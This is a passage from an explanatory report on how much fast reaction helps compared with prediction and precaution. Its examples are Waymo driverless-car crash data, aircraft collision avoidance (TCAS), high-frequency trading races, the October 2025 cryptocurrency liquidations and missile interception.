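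To work out how many of the crashes left enough time to brake, researchers would need recordings that show when each person first came into view and when they began to cross. Police reports rarely contain either time.

### Driving the whole way

Automatic emergency braking acts in the last second or two before a likely collision, after a human driver has chosen the speed, lane and following distance. A driverless car makes those earlier choices too. Waymo, which runs driverless taxis in several US cities, reports that its taxis had covered 271.3 million miles without a human driver by June 2026. It compares their crashes with an estimate of how many crashes average human drivers would have had over the same distance in the same areas.

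| Crashes with any reported injury | Expected of human drivers | Waymo | Difference |
|---|---|---|---|
| Vehicles meeting at intersections | 404 | 15 | −96% |
| One vehicle hitting another from behind | 169 | 88 | −48% |
| Pedestrians | 93 | 7 | −93% |
| Single vehicle | 72 | 2 | −97% |
| Vehicles side by side | 68 | 12 | −82% |
| Cyclists | 65 | 9 | −86% |
| Motorcyclists | 43 | 8 | −82% |

Overall, Waymo counted 82% fewer injury crashes and 95% fewer crashes with serious or fatal injuries. The company did this analysis itself and has an interest in the result, but it must report its crashes to NHTSA, it publishes the data behind the comparison, and earlier versions of the method have appeared in peer-reviewed journals.

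The least certain step is the correction for human crashes that nobody reports to the police. NHTSA estimates that 32% of injury crashes go unreported, and Waymo raises the human figure to account for them. Without that correction, the reduction in injury crashes would be about 74%. Waymo also had 82% fewer crashes in which an airbag went off, without any such correction.

These figures are weak evidence about the effect of reaction speed alone. The average for human drivers includes people who are drunk, tired, speeding or looking at a phone, problems a Waymo car never has. Waymo's cars also have better sensors than most of the vehicles in the PARTS data. More careful driving before danger appears probably explains part of the difference between Waymo's 93% reduction in pedestrian injuries and the 9% from pedestrian braking, but the comparison doesn't separate that effect from those of better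 detection and the absence of drunk drivers.

Rear-end crashes show the smallest reduction of any category, and they make up about half of Waymo's injury crashes. Waymo's table does not separate crashes in which its car hit another from those in which another car hit it. The second kind would be hard to prevent by reacting quickly, because a car stopped at a red light behind other traffic may have nowhere to go, even if it detects that the driver behind is failing to brake.

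### Replaying fatal crashes

In *Waymo Simulated Driving Behavior in Reconstructed Fatal Crashes within an Autonomous Vehicle Operating Domain* (2021), Waymo researchers Scanlon, Kusano and colleagues reconstructed 72 fatal crashes that took place in Chandler, Arizona, between 2008 and 2017. They then reran the crashes in simulation, with Waymo's software replacing one of the original drivers.

They distinguished the initiator, who made the unexpected move that led to the crash, such as running a red light, from the responder, the road user who had to deal with it.

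| Role given to Waymo's software | Simulations | Crash avoided | Crash less severe | No real change |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Initiator | 52 | 100% | 0% | 0% |
| Responder | 39 | 82% | 10% | 8% |

Fast reactions contributed little to the perfect score in the initiator's role. Software that stops at red lights and keeps to the speed limit does not start the crash. Although there were no failures in 52 runs, the true failure rate could still be as high as about 6%, and the simulations could not show whether the software might cause new kinds of crash.

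In the responder's role, which is the harder test, the software made no difference in three simulations (8%). In all three, another vehicle hit the car from behind. These crashes come closest in the study to ones that no response could prevent, because the driver behind controlled most of what determined the outcome, although a different car might have had room to pull away.

Even the 82% reflects more than reaction, because the software also drove the approach and might have been going more slowly than the original driver or have left a larger gap. Scanlon and colleagues stressed keeping safe gaps and not surprising other road users, both of which are ways to avoid conflicts. They also warned that police reports give limited information for reconstructing a crash, and that simulating each crash only once does not show how much the outcome might vary.

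### An attentive driver as the standard

Comparing a machine's response with that of a sober, watchful person helps show how much the machine adds. Waymo calls its model of such a person NIEON, short for "non-impaired, with eyes on the conflict". Deciding when that person would react is the difficult part.

Laboratory reaction times are not much use here because they are measured from a clear signal, such as a light coming on. On the road, a car waiting to turn may creep forward, pause and then pull out, with no single moment when the signal appears. Engström, Liu and colleagues (2024), in *Modeling road user response timing in naturalistic traffic conflicts*, proposed starting from what the driver expects. The driver first assumes that the other car will wait, and evidence against this builds up until the driver has to accept that it is pulling out.

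In each conflict, the method marks when the evidence begins to contradict the original expectation and when an attentive driver would clearly see the need to act. The longer the interval between these two moments, the longer the model takes to react after the first. It therefore responds faster to a car that swerves across the road than to one that drifts across. Engström and colleagues fitted this relationship to recordings of real crashes and near misses.

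Waymo researchers then tested NIEON and their own software in the responder's role in reconstructed fatal conflicts from the Chandler area. *Collision Avoidance Effectiveness of an Automated Driving System Using a Human Driver Behavior Reference Model in Reconstructed Fatal Collisions* (2022) reports that NIEON avoided 62.5% of the crashes and Waymo's software avoided 75%. NIEON reduced the risk of serious injury by 84%, and Waymo's software reduced it by 93%. Most of the benefit over the original drivers thus came from paying attention, and Waymo's software added a smaller amount.

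NIEON models how a driver responds once a conflict has begun, not whether the driver would have noticed a school or a row of parked cars and slowed down half a minute earlier. A machine can therefore respond better than NIEON and still be less cautious than a good driver. Waymo relied on this kind of comparison after one of its cars hit a child in Santa Monica, which left open whether a careful person would have been driving at that speed.

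NIEON is also hard to use with the mileage figures. To calculate a crash rate for attentive, sober drivers, researchers would need to know how many miles people drive in that condition, and Waymo says this data is not readily available.

### Cars that announce their plans

A machine doesn't have to predict what another will do if the other transmits its planned actions. This can help cars with adaptive cruise control, which uses radar to measure the distance to the car ahead and adjusts the speed to keep a set time gap. In a line of such cars, the first can slow slightly, the second a little more, and traffic further back may stop, even if no car is close to a crash. Engineers call a line "string stable" if disturbances shrink as they pass from car to car.

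Ploeg, van de Wouw and Nijmeijer (2014), in *Lp String Stability of Cascaded Systems*, compared a radar-only controller with one that also received a radio message from the car ahead. The message contained the acceleration that the car ahead had just commanded, which its engine or brakes had not yet delivered. For the radar-only version of their controller, the shortest string-stable time gap *h* works out as

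*h* = √(2/*k*),

where *k* is how strongly the car accelerates in response to an error in the gap. With their value of 0.2 m/s² per metre, *h* is about 3.2 s. Latency does not appear in the formula, so faster radar alone would not shorten the gap. It would help only indirectly, by letting the designers raise *k* without making the car unstable. At a *k* of 1, the gap would still be at least 1.4 s.

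With the broadcast, the gap fell to about 0.7 s. At 25 m/s (56 mph), this reduces the following distance from 79 m to 17 m. The remaining limit comes from the radio link's delay of about 0.15 s. If messages arrived instantly, any gap would be string stable in this model, because each car could begin to slow at the same moment as the one ahead. Tests of the broadcasting system on six real cars matched the theory.

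Drivers would find a gap of 3.2 s irritatingly long, because other cars would keep moving into it. Carmakers sell systems with shorter gaps and accept the resulting instability. Gunter, Gloudemans and colleagues (2021), in *Are Commercially Implemented Adaptive Cruise Control Systems String Stable?*, tested seven models on sale in the United States and found that none was string stable.

String stability is separate from crash avoidance. In the earlier example, the Responsibility-Sensitive Safety rule required 19.7 m at 25 m/s for a car that responds in 0.2 s, slightly more than the 17 m that the broadcasting cars leave. That gap is safe only if the messages are true and keep arriving. If the radio fails, the car has to drop back quickly. A faulty or deliberately false message could also report gentle braking when the car ahead is about to brake hard. The follower would then have to rely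 on its radar at a distance it had chosen because it trusted the messages.

### How two aircraft agree

Airliners carry a system that goes a step further and settles in advance who will do what. The Traffic Alert and Collision Avoidance System, TCAS, questions the transponders of nearby aircraft about once a second. The delay in the reply gives the distance, and the reply itself usually contains the altitude. From these, TCAS estimates the time until the aircraft are closest. The US Federal Aviation Administration's handbook *Introduction to TCAS II Version 7.1* (2011) sets out what happens next:

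1. Between 20 and 48 s before the closest point, depending on altitude, TCAS warns the crew that there is traffic nearby.
2. Between 15 and 35 s before it, TCAS works out how much vertical separation a climb would give and how much a descent would give. It assumes that the pilot takes 5 s to respond.
3. It picks the direction that gives more room, with a preference for one that does not take the aircraft through the other's altitude.
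4. It sends the choice to the other aircraft, whose TCAS then picks the opposite direction.
5. It tells the crew to climb or descend.

If both aircraft pick the same direction at the same moment, the one with the higher transponder identification number switches to the other. This arbitrary rule works because every aircraft has a different number and every TCAS applies the same rule, whereas two people dodging each other in a corridor have no such convention.

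Suppose two aircraft are approaching head-on at the same altitude, 30 s apart. After the 5 s delay, a pilot who climbs at the standard rate of 1,500 ft a minute gains a little under 600 ft by the time they meet. If one climbs and the other descends, they pass almost 1,200 ft apart. If both climb, they are still at the same altitude, and quicker pilots would not change that because both aircraft would climb sooner.

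TCAS forecasts the aircraft's paths, but when both aircraft carry it, the units coordinate their advice and don't have to predict the other crew's choice. If the other aircraft has only a transponder, TCAS has to assume that aircraft will stay roughly on its current path, and must revise its advice if the aircraft deviates. Coordination also depends on crews following the advice, which one crew did not do over Überlingen in 2002.

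### Why the instructions stop near the ground

TCAS stops issuing instructions to climb or descend within about 1,000 ft of the ground, and stops issuing new instructions to descend slightly higher up. An aircraft 300 ft up that descended at 1,500 ft a minute would reach the ground in 12 s. Climbing can also be difficult for an aircraft flying slowly with its wheels and flaps down. Near an airport, aircraft routinely pass close to one another on purpose, so a system that forecasts from present motion would often instruct crews to abandon safe landings. Emergency braking is delayed because of the same trade-off, but here a false alarm could itself be dangerous.

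On 29 January 2025, a regional jet landing at Reagan National Airport in Washington collided with an Army helicopter about 300 ft above the Potomac River, killing all 67 people on the two aircraft. According to the preliminary report of the National Transportation Safety Board (NTSB), the US accident investigator, the jet's TCAS gave its crew a spoken traffic warning about 20 s before the collision. The system gave no instruction to climb, because the jet was too low.

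Twenty seconds is longer than the 15 s that TCAS allows at the lowest altitudes where it still gives instructions to manoeuvre. TCAS had therefore detected the other aircraft in time for a manoeuvre, but its designers had turned off these instructions at that height. One collision is not enough to conclude that they should have left the instructions on, because it does not show how many landings the instructions would have disrupted or whether some of those would have ended in a crash.

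With no instruction from TCAS, safety depended on the crews seeing each other and on the routes keeping them apart. The helicopter's crew had told the controller that they could see the jet and would stay clear of it. The route offered little protection if the helicopter's crew was mistaken, because the NTSB calculated that a helicopter at the route's maximum altitude could pass as little as 75 ft below an aircraft approaching that runway.

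The danger had been visible in the records for years. The NTSB counted 15,214 occasions between October 2021 and December 2024 when an airliner and a helicopter near the airport came within one nautical mile of each other horizontally and 400 ft vertically. On 85 of those occasions, they were less than 1,500 ft apart horizontally and 200 ft vertically. In March 2025 the board recommended closing that part of the helicopter route whenever aircraft were using the runway, and the Federal Aviation Administration agreed. The change did not require faster equipment or better predictions of what either crew would do.

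## Exchange records of high-frequency trading

Financial markets are one of the best places to study very fast reactions because exchanges record the arrival of every order to within a tiny fraction of a second. Police reports, by contrast, rarely show when a danger first became visible. The fastest market participants are high-frequency traders, firms whose computers can send or cancel an order within microseconds (millionths of a second).

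### How a market maker earns and loses money

A typical exchange keeps an order book for each share, listing the standing offers to buy and sell. Each offer, or quote, gives a price and a quantity. When a new order matches a quote, the exchange carries out the trade. The quote with the best price has priority, and if several quotes have the same price, the oldest goes first. The exchange handles orders for a share one at a time.

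A market maker is a trader who keeps quotes on both sides of the book. Suppose a market maker offers to buy 1,000 shares at £9.99 and to sell 1,000 at £10.01. If investors accept both offers in full, the market maker earns £20. Investors pay the 2p gap, called the spread, to trade immediately. Traders who post quotes supply liquidity, and those who accept them take it.

Public news can make a quote stale. If the price of a closely related asset jumps and the shares are now worth £10.10, anyone who buys 1,000 at the old price of £10.01 gains £90 at the market maker's expense. Traders call this sniping. A market maker with lower latency than everyone else can avoid the loss entirely by cancelling the quote before the first sniper's order arrives, without knowing who the snipers are or what they want.

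Speed is much less useful against someone who knows more than the market does. Suppose an investor has studied the company's accounts and correctly concluded that the shares are worth only £9.50. The investor sells 1,000 shares to the market maker at £9.99, and the market maker loses £490. The market maker could observe nothing before the sale, so it had no time to react. If the investor had sold in ten lots of 100, a fast market maker could have lowered its price after the first lot and lost only £49, but it could not have avoided that loss.

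Market makers protect themselves by charging everyone a wider spread. Suppose a fraction *q* of traders know that the true value is 50p above or below the middle of the spread, and the rest know nothing. The market maker earns half the spread, *s*, on each share it trades with uninformed traders and loses 50 − *s* pence on each share it trades with informed ones. It breaks even when

(1 − *q*)*s* = *q*(50 − *s*), which gives *s* = 50*q*.

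If 2% of traders are informed, *s* is 1p, as in the example. If the true figure is 4%, with *s* still at 1p, the market maker loses an average of 1p on every share. The wider spread is a precaution, and setting it requires an estimate of how many traders are informed, but not which ones.

### Races on the London Stock Exchange

To find out how often firms race over stale quotes, researchers need records of the attempts that failed. An ordinary record of the order book contains only events that changed the book. If five firms try to buy at a stale price and one succeeds, the record shows that purchase but not the other four orders, which expired because there was nothing left to buy. If the market maker also tried to cancel the quote but was too late, that attempt is missing too.

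*Quantifying the high-frequency trading "arms race"* (Aquilina, Budish and O'Neill, 2021) uses data that the UK's financial regulator required the London Stock Exchange to hand over. The data include every message between traders and the exchange, about 2.2 billion, for 350 large companies over 43 trading days in 2015. The paper counts a race when at least two participants acted on the same share at the same price, at least one was trying to trade, and some succeeded while others failed.

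The attempts also had to be so close together that the second could not have been a response to the first. The exchange typically took about 150 microseconds to process a message and report the result, and the fastest firms needed at least another 29 microseconds to respond. Two orders that arrived 50 microseconds apart were therefore most likely responses to a signal that both firms had seen.

Shares in the FTSE 100, the index of the largest companies, averaged 537 races a day each, or about one a minute. The most common winning margin was 5 to 10 microseconds. Races took up only 0.043 seconds of the trading day for each share but accounted for 22% of the value traded. In about 4% of races, the message that reached the exchange first lost because small random delays inside the exchange let another overtake it.

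Traders trying to take the quote (snipers) won about 90% of the races, and those trying to cancel it won 10%. The 10% figure understates how well cancellation works, because a market maker who cancels before anyone tries to trade has not taken part in a race. Still, it shows that being fast is often not enough. Six firms won 82% of the races, and other traders had posted 58% of the quotes that snipers took.

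The average race was worth only about £2, and about a fifth left the winner with a loss a second later. Races cost investors about 53p for every £10,000 traded outside them. Aquilina and colleagues calculated that eliminating races would cut investors' cost of trading by 17%. They estimated that races were worth about £60 million a year in the UK and $5 billion a year in stock markets worldwide. The global figure is much less certain because it extrapolates from nine weeks on one exchange, and other reasonable definitions of a race gave totals from $2.3 billion to $8.4 billion.

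Prices tend to move against a market maker after a trade, and the same data give a rough idea of how much of this problem speed could solve. Races accounted for about 31% of the movement, and the rest came from trades with no visible race. Some of those may have been sniping by a single firm with no competitors, but many were probably trades with people who knew more or who were placing large orders.

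Message data show who sent an order, when and at what price, but not why. A firm sends the same cancellation message whether it is reacting to news, has reached its risk limit or has a software fault. Public data show even less. *Packets, Transactions and Queues* (2026), a study of data from the American exchange CME, found trades only microseconds apart but could not determine whether one trader had reacted to another, several had reacted to the same signal, or the exchange had processed waiting orders together. Working out a firm's reasons would require its code and internal records.

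### Why faster firms keep racing

The time a market maker has to cancel a stale quote depends on how fast its rivals are. Suppose ten equally fast firms see the same news, and one of them has a quote to cancel while the other nine want to trade against it. The market maker has a one in ten chance of reaching the exchange first, and that chance stays the same if all ten firms become a hundred times faster.

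*The High-Frequency Trading Arms Race* (Budish, Cramton and Shim, 2015) traces the problem to the design of exchanges. Because trading is continuous and the exchange handles orders one at a time, someone always comes first and takes the profit, even when everyone learns the news at the same moment. Slides on their work, *A Market Design Perspective HFT Debate*, describe the available profit as looking like a "constant" that the arms race has not competed away. *Evolution of Market Microstructure in the Age of AI* (2026) likens the contest to a prisoner's dilemma. Each firm has to pay for speed to avoid losing money to faster firms, but when all of them pay, none gains an advantage and investors bear the cost.

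Opportunities to snipe remained common. *Data-Driven Measures of High-Frequency Trading* (2026) counted an average of 68 a day per stock across 120 US companies between 2010 and 2023. It inferred them from changes in quotes, so it does not show how many firms competed for each one.

Budish and colleagues proposed replacing continuous trading with frequent batch auctions. The exchange would collect orders for a fixed interval, such as a tenth of a second, and then match them all at a single price. Suppose a sniper reacts to news in 1.0 ms and a market maker in 1.1 ms. In continuous trading the sniper always wins. With an auction every 100 ms, the sniper wins only if the news arrives between 1.1 and 1.0 ms before an auction, about one time in a thousand. Even then, if several snipers want the shares, they have to outbid each other, which pushes the price towards the new value and gives most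 of the gain back to the market maker.

The auction would not protect a market maker from the investor who had studied the accounts, because that investor's advantage lasts for days. It would also make everyone wait a little. The estimated saving of 17% is based on races in a continuous market, so it doesn't account for other ways traders might adapt to auctions.

Defenders of high-frequency trading point out that trading has become cheaper as computers have replaced people. *Evolution of Market Microstructure in the Age of AI* cites earlier research showing that algorithmic trading narrowed spreads and made quotes more informative. In *High-Frequency Trading and Price Discovery*, Brogaard, Hendershott and Riordan found that high-frequency traders help prices reach the right level, because they tend to trade in the direction of lasting price changes and against temporary errors. They do this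 when they take other people's quotes, but they lose out on average when others take theirs.

Both sides can be right, since replacing people with computers may have brought large benefits even if saving the last few microseconds brings none. Aquilina and colleagues accept that electronic trading lowered costs, but note that most of the drop seems to have happened by the mid-2000s.

The fastest firms send prices between Chicago and New York by microwave, which heavy rain disrupts, while slower traders use cables. To test the effect of this last improvement in speed, Sokolov (2017), working with Andriy Shkilko, compared US markets with and without such disruptions in *Three Essays on Liquidity in Modern Markets*. When rain removed the fastest firms' advantage, market makers lost less to better-informed traders, liquidity improved and prices became less volatile. Markets also became more liquid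 when a change in a network company's business model narrowed the differences in speed. The rain results are strong evidence that differences in speed harm markets, because traders do not choose when it rains. They do not show what would happen if every trader slowed by the same amount.

### Speed bumps

Some exchanges have tried a simpler remedy than auctions, a deliberate delay known as a speed bump. *Do speed bumps curb low-latency trading?* (2019) lists examples in the United States, Canada and Germany, with delays of up to 9 ms. Some speed bumps delay everyone, which by itself does not change who arrives first. Others delay only traders who want to trade against a quote. If that delay is 1 ms, a market maker who reacts 0.5 ms more slowly than a sniper can still cancel in time.

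The German exchange Eurex introduced such a delay in 2019. *Securing Passive Liquidity* (Le Moign, 2024) compared trades in French share options there with similar trades that the delay did not affect. Liquidity on Eurex improved, and market makers lost less to better-informed traders. *Adverse Selection, Speed Bumps and Asset Market Quality* found similar benefits on the betting exchange Betfair, where longer delays led to narrower spreads, larger quotes and more trading.

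Suppose an investor buys a large number of shares by sending orders to several exchanges at once, including the Canadian exchange TSX Alpha. The order to Alpha waits for 1 to 3 ms, while the others go through immediately. A fast market maker on Alpha can see the other purchases, guess that a large buyer is active and withdraw its quote before the delayed order arrives. *The Value of a Millisecond* (Chen, Foley and colleagues, 2017) found that the delay raised the profits of Alpha's fast market makers at the expense of other market makers and of the market as a whole. But Alpha changed its fees at the same time, so the effect of the delay is hard to isolate, and some research on the change has not found harm to the wider market.

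The Canadian case shows how speed can sometimes make up for not knowing what a trader wants. Other traders cannot see a large buyer's plan until the first order executes, but they can then detect it in the few milliseconds before the last order executes. The market maker needs only a crude model of the buyer's intent, in which a burst of buying elsewhere means that more is coming. In this case, the market maker profited at the investor's expense.

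### Extreme price moves

High-frequency traders usually have no obligation to keep trading when prices fall or rise sharply. Their speed could let them buy from desperate sellers or withdraw before the price falls further. Sokolov examined which they do in the second essay of his thesis, written with Jonathan Brogaard and four other researchers. The data covered trades in the shares of 40 large companies on Nasdaq in 2008 and 2009, and marked every trade that involved any of 26 high-frequency firms. The researchers selected the most extreme 0.1% of 10-second price changes, about 45,200 in all, with an average move of nearly 0.5%.

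On average, the fast traders slightly dampened these moves. They traded 2,296 shares in the direction of the move by taking quotes and 2,539 against it by supplying them, a net 243 shares against it. They supplied more when the move was larger, whether or not the price later recovered. There was no sign that they had started the moves, since they were trading the other way in the 10 seconds beforehand.

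This average combines two opposite patterns. When only one company's shares had an extreme move, the fast traders supplied a net 1,296 shares. When two or more companies had extreme moves at once, as happened in 57% of cases, the traders took a net 549 shares per company, which added to the move. They also stopped supplying shares when one company had a long series of extreme moves, usually after the fourth.

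The firms were equally fast in both situations, so speed cannot explain the difference. Sokolov and his co-authors suggest that risk limits do. Traders can spread the risk of one falling share across many others, but if they buy ten falling shares, they may lose on all of them at once. The researchers estimated that the amount the firms stood to lose in the next 10 seconds if prices moved badly rose from $936 with one extreme move to more than $5,000 with over ten. These are small sums for 26 firms combined, and the researchers could not see any firm's capital or full holdings, so the explanation is plausible but unproven. It fits the Flash Crash of May 2010, when many shares fell together and high-frequency traders cut back.

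The finding that fast traders help in the simpler case is also open to dispute. The data covered only Nasdaq, which handled 30% to 40% of trading in these shares, so the firms might have supplied liquidity there while taking it elsewhere. Desagre, Laly and colleagues (2019) studied extreme price moves lasting 1.5 seconds in 74 Nasdaq shares and found that high-frequency traders made them significantly worse, while slower traders helped prices recover. The two results could both be right if fast traders take quotes in the first second or two and supply them over the rest of the 10 seconds. Testing this would require following the same price moves at both timescales.

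### The cryptocurrency liquidations of October 2025

Cryptocurrency exchanges let traders bet with mostly borrowed money, and they protect themselves by automatically closing losing bets, which is called liquidation. In *Autodeleveraging*, Chitra (2025) gives the example of a trader who puts up $1,000 to hold a $10,000 position. A 10% fall in the price would wipe out the $1,000, so the exchange might sell the position once the price has fallen by 9%. If the price falls by 12% before the sale goes through, the loss is $1,200 and someone else has to cover the remaining $200.

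An insurance fund usually covers the shortfall. If the fund runs out, the exchange resorts to auto-deleveraging, in which it closes winning traders' positions and uses part of their profits to cover the rest. This protects the exchange but can create new risks for its customers. For instance, a trader who had bet on a fall to hedge coins held elsewhere would lose that hedge during a crash and might sell the coins.

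Low latency helps a single account because selling sooner prevents the $200 shortfall. But when thousands of accounts reach their limits together, the forced sales push the price down and trigger more liquidations. On 10 October 2025, after news about tariffs, cryptocurrency prices fell sharply for about half an hour. *Cryptoasset service providers as financial intermediaries*, a report from the Bank for International Settlements, puts reported losses from liquidations at $19 billion. The true figure was higher, because many exchanges publish only one or two liquidations per second.

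Other automatic systems added to the losses. Binance, a large exchange, had a brief outage under the load, which stopped some customers from closing their positions. Prices on Binance then diverged from those elsewhere, and one token that was supposed to be worth a dollar fell to 65 cents there. Traders had been using it and two other affected tokens as security for their bets, and the tokens' fall in value on Binance reportedly led to another $600 million of customer losses through liquidation.

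Garcia Seuma (2026), in *Measuring the engine of a liquidation cascade*, estimated the strength of this feedback on Hyperliquid, an exchange that publishes every forced trade. The measure is the branching ratio,

λ = (price fall per dollar of forced sales) × (forced sales per unit of price fall).

During the worst half hour, each $1 million of forced sales lowered the price of Bitcoin by about 0.0033%, and a 1% fall in the price forced about $59 million of sales. Each $1 million of forced sales therefore led to about $195,000 more, so λ, the ratio of new forced sales to the sales that triggered them, was about 0.195. A chain reaction multiplies the original sales by 1/(1 − λ), or about 1.24 here, and would sustain itself only if λ reached 1.

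Feedback within Hyperliquid was therefore modest, partly because of the exchange's design. A backstop fund took over 63% of the value of the positions to be sold without putting them on the open market. In the worst minute, it took $576 million out of $641 million. Hyperliquid also used auto-deleveraging, which according to Chitra closed $2.1 billion of positions in 12 minutes. Chitra estimated that this took $45 million to $52 million more from winning traders than was needed to cover the losses.

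The low branching ratio does not mean feedback was weak across the whole market. BIS reports that Hyperliquid had only 5% of open cryptocurrency futures positions before the crash, so most of the positions that a price fall could liquidate were on other exchanges. Garcia Seuma did not measure liquidations triggered by sales on other exchanges, and predicts that feedback was stronger on exchanges without a backstop.

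The severity of a crash was also hard to forecast. Garcia Seuma found that, in seven large cryptocurrency crashes between 2022 and 2025, neither the amount of borrowing beforehand nor how easily sales moved the price, alone or combined, predicted how much the initial selling would be amplified. A map of the prices at which accounts face liquidation might predict this better, but the records needed to build one went back only to May 2025.

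Borrowing less is a precaution that requires no such forecast. A trader who puts up $1,000 to hold a position worth $3,000 loses $360 in a 12% fall and doesn't need a fast liquidation system. The position also doesn't add to the forced selling, but the trader gives up most of the profit if the price rises.

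## Missile defence: engineering assessments and the combat record

Missile defence means destroying an attacking missile or its warhead before it arrives. In the last few seconds, an interceptor depends heavily on fast reactions because it has to follow the target's movements. Faster reactions help a defender much less in deciding which objects to chase and how many interceptors to fire at them.

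### Steering towards a moving target

Sailors know that if another ship stays on the same bearing while it gets closer, the two will collide. Many guided interceptors use this fact to cause a collision, with a steering rule called proportional navigation. Many times a second, the interceptor does the following:

1. Its sensor measures the direction of the target, known as the line of sight.
2. Its computer works out how fast the line of sight is rotating.
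3. It multiplies that rate by the closing speed and by a constant *N*, usually between 3 and 5. The result is a sideways acceleration.
4. Fins or thrusters push the interceptor that way, which slows the rotation.

Suppose the interceptor and target are closing at 1,000 m/s and the line of sight is rotating at 0.01 radians (about 0.6°) a second. With *N* = 4, the interceptor accelerates sideways at 40 m/s², or about 4 g. Once the rotation stops, the two are on a collision course.

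Proportional navigation is a reactive policy with a simple physical forecast built in. If neither object changed course, the interceptor would miss by the closing speed times the rotation rate of the line of sight times the square of the time left. With 5 s left in this example, the miss would be 250 m, and the interceptor steers to remove it. This method requires no information about the target's destination or the attacker's intentions.

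An interceptor's latency matters when the target swerves. If the target begins to accelerate sideways at *a* and the interceptor takes τ seconds to respond, the target will have moved ½*a*τ² from its expected path by then. At 5 g (about 50 m/s²), that is 0.25 m for a latency of 0.1 s and 6.25 m for 0.5 s.

The target has also picked up sideways speed, so an interceptor that can only match its acceleration never catches up. If the interceptor can accelerate at *b*, which is greater than *a*, the gap grows to at most

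½*a*τ² × *b*/(*b* − *a*)

before it starts to shrink. The table shows this largest gap for a target that turns steadily at 5 g, assuming the interceptor turns as hard as it can once it responds.

| Interceptor's acceleration | Latency 0.1 s | Latency 0.5 s |
|---|---|---|
| 5 g | Keeps growing | Keeps growing |
| 6 g | 1.5 m | 37.5 m |
| 10 g | 0.5 m | 12.5 m |
| 15 g | 0.4 m | 9.4 m |

The target must time its swerve well to turn the largest gap into a miss, because swerving too early gives the interceptor time to recover. Even without latency, an interceptor using proportional navigation needs a large acceleration advantage, because it responds only as the line of sight begins to turn. With *N* = 3 and a target that turns steadily throughout, the interceptor eventually needs three times the target's acceleration. A version that also measures the target's acceleration and allows for it needs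 only 1.5 times the target's acceleration, so a better forecast of the target's motion can make up for some lack of agility.

An interceptor that has to strike its target directly has tight margins. The American Physical Society's *Strategic Ballistic Missile Defense* (2025), a study of defences against long-range missiles, notes that a warhead is only about a metre long. For interceptors that would hit a missile while its engines are burning, it assumes a total lag of less than 0.1 s and an acceleration of 15 g in the final approach.

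### Guns and short-range rockets

Reaction speed helps most in short-range defence. Many warships carry radar-guided guns, such as the American Phalanx, that can find, track and fire at an incoming missile automatically. A missile flying at 300 m/s covers the last 1.5 km in 5 s, and one at 900 m/s covers it in 1.7 s. A machine that starts firing within 0.2 s can spend most of that time shooting, while a crew that takes 2 s to confirm the target might not fire at the faster missile before it hits.

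A shell cannot steer, so the gun has to aim at where the missile will be when the shell arrives. If the shell takes 1 s to arrive, a missile that starts turning at 5 g as the gun fires will be 25 m from the expected spot. If the shell takes 0.3 s, the missile will be only about 2 m away, and a burst of shells may cover that distance. The missile also has to hit the ship, which limits how far it can swerve. The gun therefore does not need to predict the attacker's intent once the target is known to be hostile, but that identification can be wrong, and air defences have sometimes shot down friendly aircraft.

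Israel's Iron Dome defends towns against short-range rockets, most of which cannot steer after launch. Its radar tracks a rocket long enough to estimate its path, and a computer calculates where it will land. The system launches an interceptor if the rocket is heading for a town or another protected site, and normally lets it fall if it is heading for open ground.

Without air resistance, a rocket launched at 45° and 443 m/s would land 20 km away after about 64 s. A 1% error in the measured speed shifts the predicted landing point by about 400 m, so tracking the rocket for longer before deciding is worthwhile. The system has time to do this because a few seconds of tracking take up only a small part of the flight.

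Iron Dome forecasts where a rocket will land from its physical path, not from the attacker's intent. It has to stop a rocket heading for a town and can ignore one heading for a field, wherever the attacker was aiming. The forecast works because the attacker has no more choices to make after launch. If the rocket can steer, its present path no longer determines where it will land.

The American Physical Society cites published claims that Iron Dome disables 80–90% of the rockets it engages, or 40–45% of those launched against the area it defends. These figures imply that the system engages about half of the rockets launched, which saves many interceptors. The interceptors can tolerate a larger miss because they explode near a rocket instead of having to hit it.

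### The first minutes of a long-range missile

An intercontinental ballistic missile, or ICBM, is much harder to stop. The American Physical Society considered whether the United States could stop one launched from North Korea, or ten launched in quick succession. The flight to Boston takes about 40 minutes. The engines burn for the first three to five minutes, the boost phase. The warhead then coasts through space for 20 to 30 minutes, the midcourse phase, and re-enters the atmosphere in less than a minute.

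Attacking a missile in its boost phase has advantages, because the burning engines are easy to see and the missile has not yet released its warhead, but interceptors have very little time to reach it. The table gives the study's estimates for two North Korean missiles, including how many interceptors the United States would need in orbit to keep enough within range at all times.

| | Hwasong-15 (liquid fuel) | Hwasong-18 (solid fuel) |
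|---|---|---|
| Sensors detect the launch | 45 s | 30 s |
| Interceptors can fire | 65 s | 45 s |
| Deadline for protecting all US cities | 260 s | 145 s |
| Interceptors needed for one missile | 400 | 1,600 |
| The same, with 30 s to decide | 500 | 3,600 |
| Interceptors needed for ten missiles | 4,000 | 16,000 |
| The same, with 30 s to decide | 5,500 | 36,000 |

The interceptor numbers are optimistic because they are based on every interceptor working and on later deadlines of 285 s and 165 s, which leave Alaska and some northern cities unprotected.

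Faster computers would help only slightly. The defence fires 15 s after detecting a Hwasong-18, and it needs some of that time to see which way the missile is heading. The study calculated that a 30 s wait would cut the reach of a fast interceptor based outside North Korea by about 135 km, so saving all 15 s would extend it by roughly 70 km. An earlier study by the US National Academies found that firing any sooner would be counterproductive. The American Physical Society says better sensors and machine learning might save some time, but nobody has measured how much.

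The study found no safe place on land, at sea or in the air from which even a 5 km/s interceptor could protect Boston from a Hwasong-18 launched from north-central North Korea. Interceptors in orbit avoid this problem, but each one spends most of its time over other parts of the world. The Hwasong-18 also burns faster than the Hwasong-15, which leaves interceptors less time to reach it. Because the area an interceptor can cover grows with the square of the distance it can travel, defending against the Hwasong-18 requires about four times as many interceptors.

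The 30 s for a decision would let people check whether the launch was an ICBM, another type of missile or a trick. Providing that time against ten Hwasong-18s would require 20,000 more interceptors. The alternative is to fire almost automatically, which could add to mutual alarm because interceptors that missed would come down in China or Russia.

A missile can also start towards one city and then veer towards another. The defence could try to predict the real target, or it could avoid the need for a prediction by intercepting early enough to protect every city within the missile's reach. For a Hwasong-15 heading towards Los Angeles, protecting that city alone would allow 285 s, while also protecting Alaska would allow only 260 s.

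Cost also favours the attacker. The study estimated that an extra ICBM would cost about $20 million and that the defence would have to spend roughly 1,000 times as much to counter it. Cheaper rockets and satellites might cut the defence's costs by a factor of ten or more, but a tenfold cut would still leave a ratio of about 100 to 1.

### Telling a warhead from a balloon

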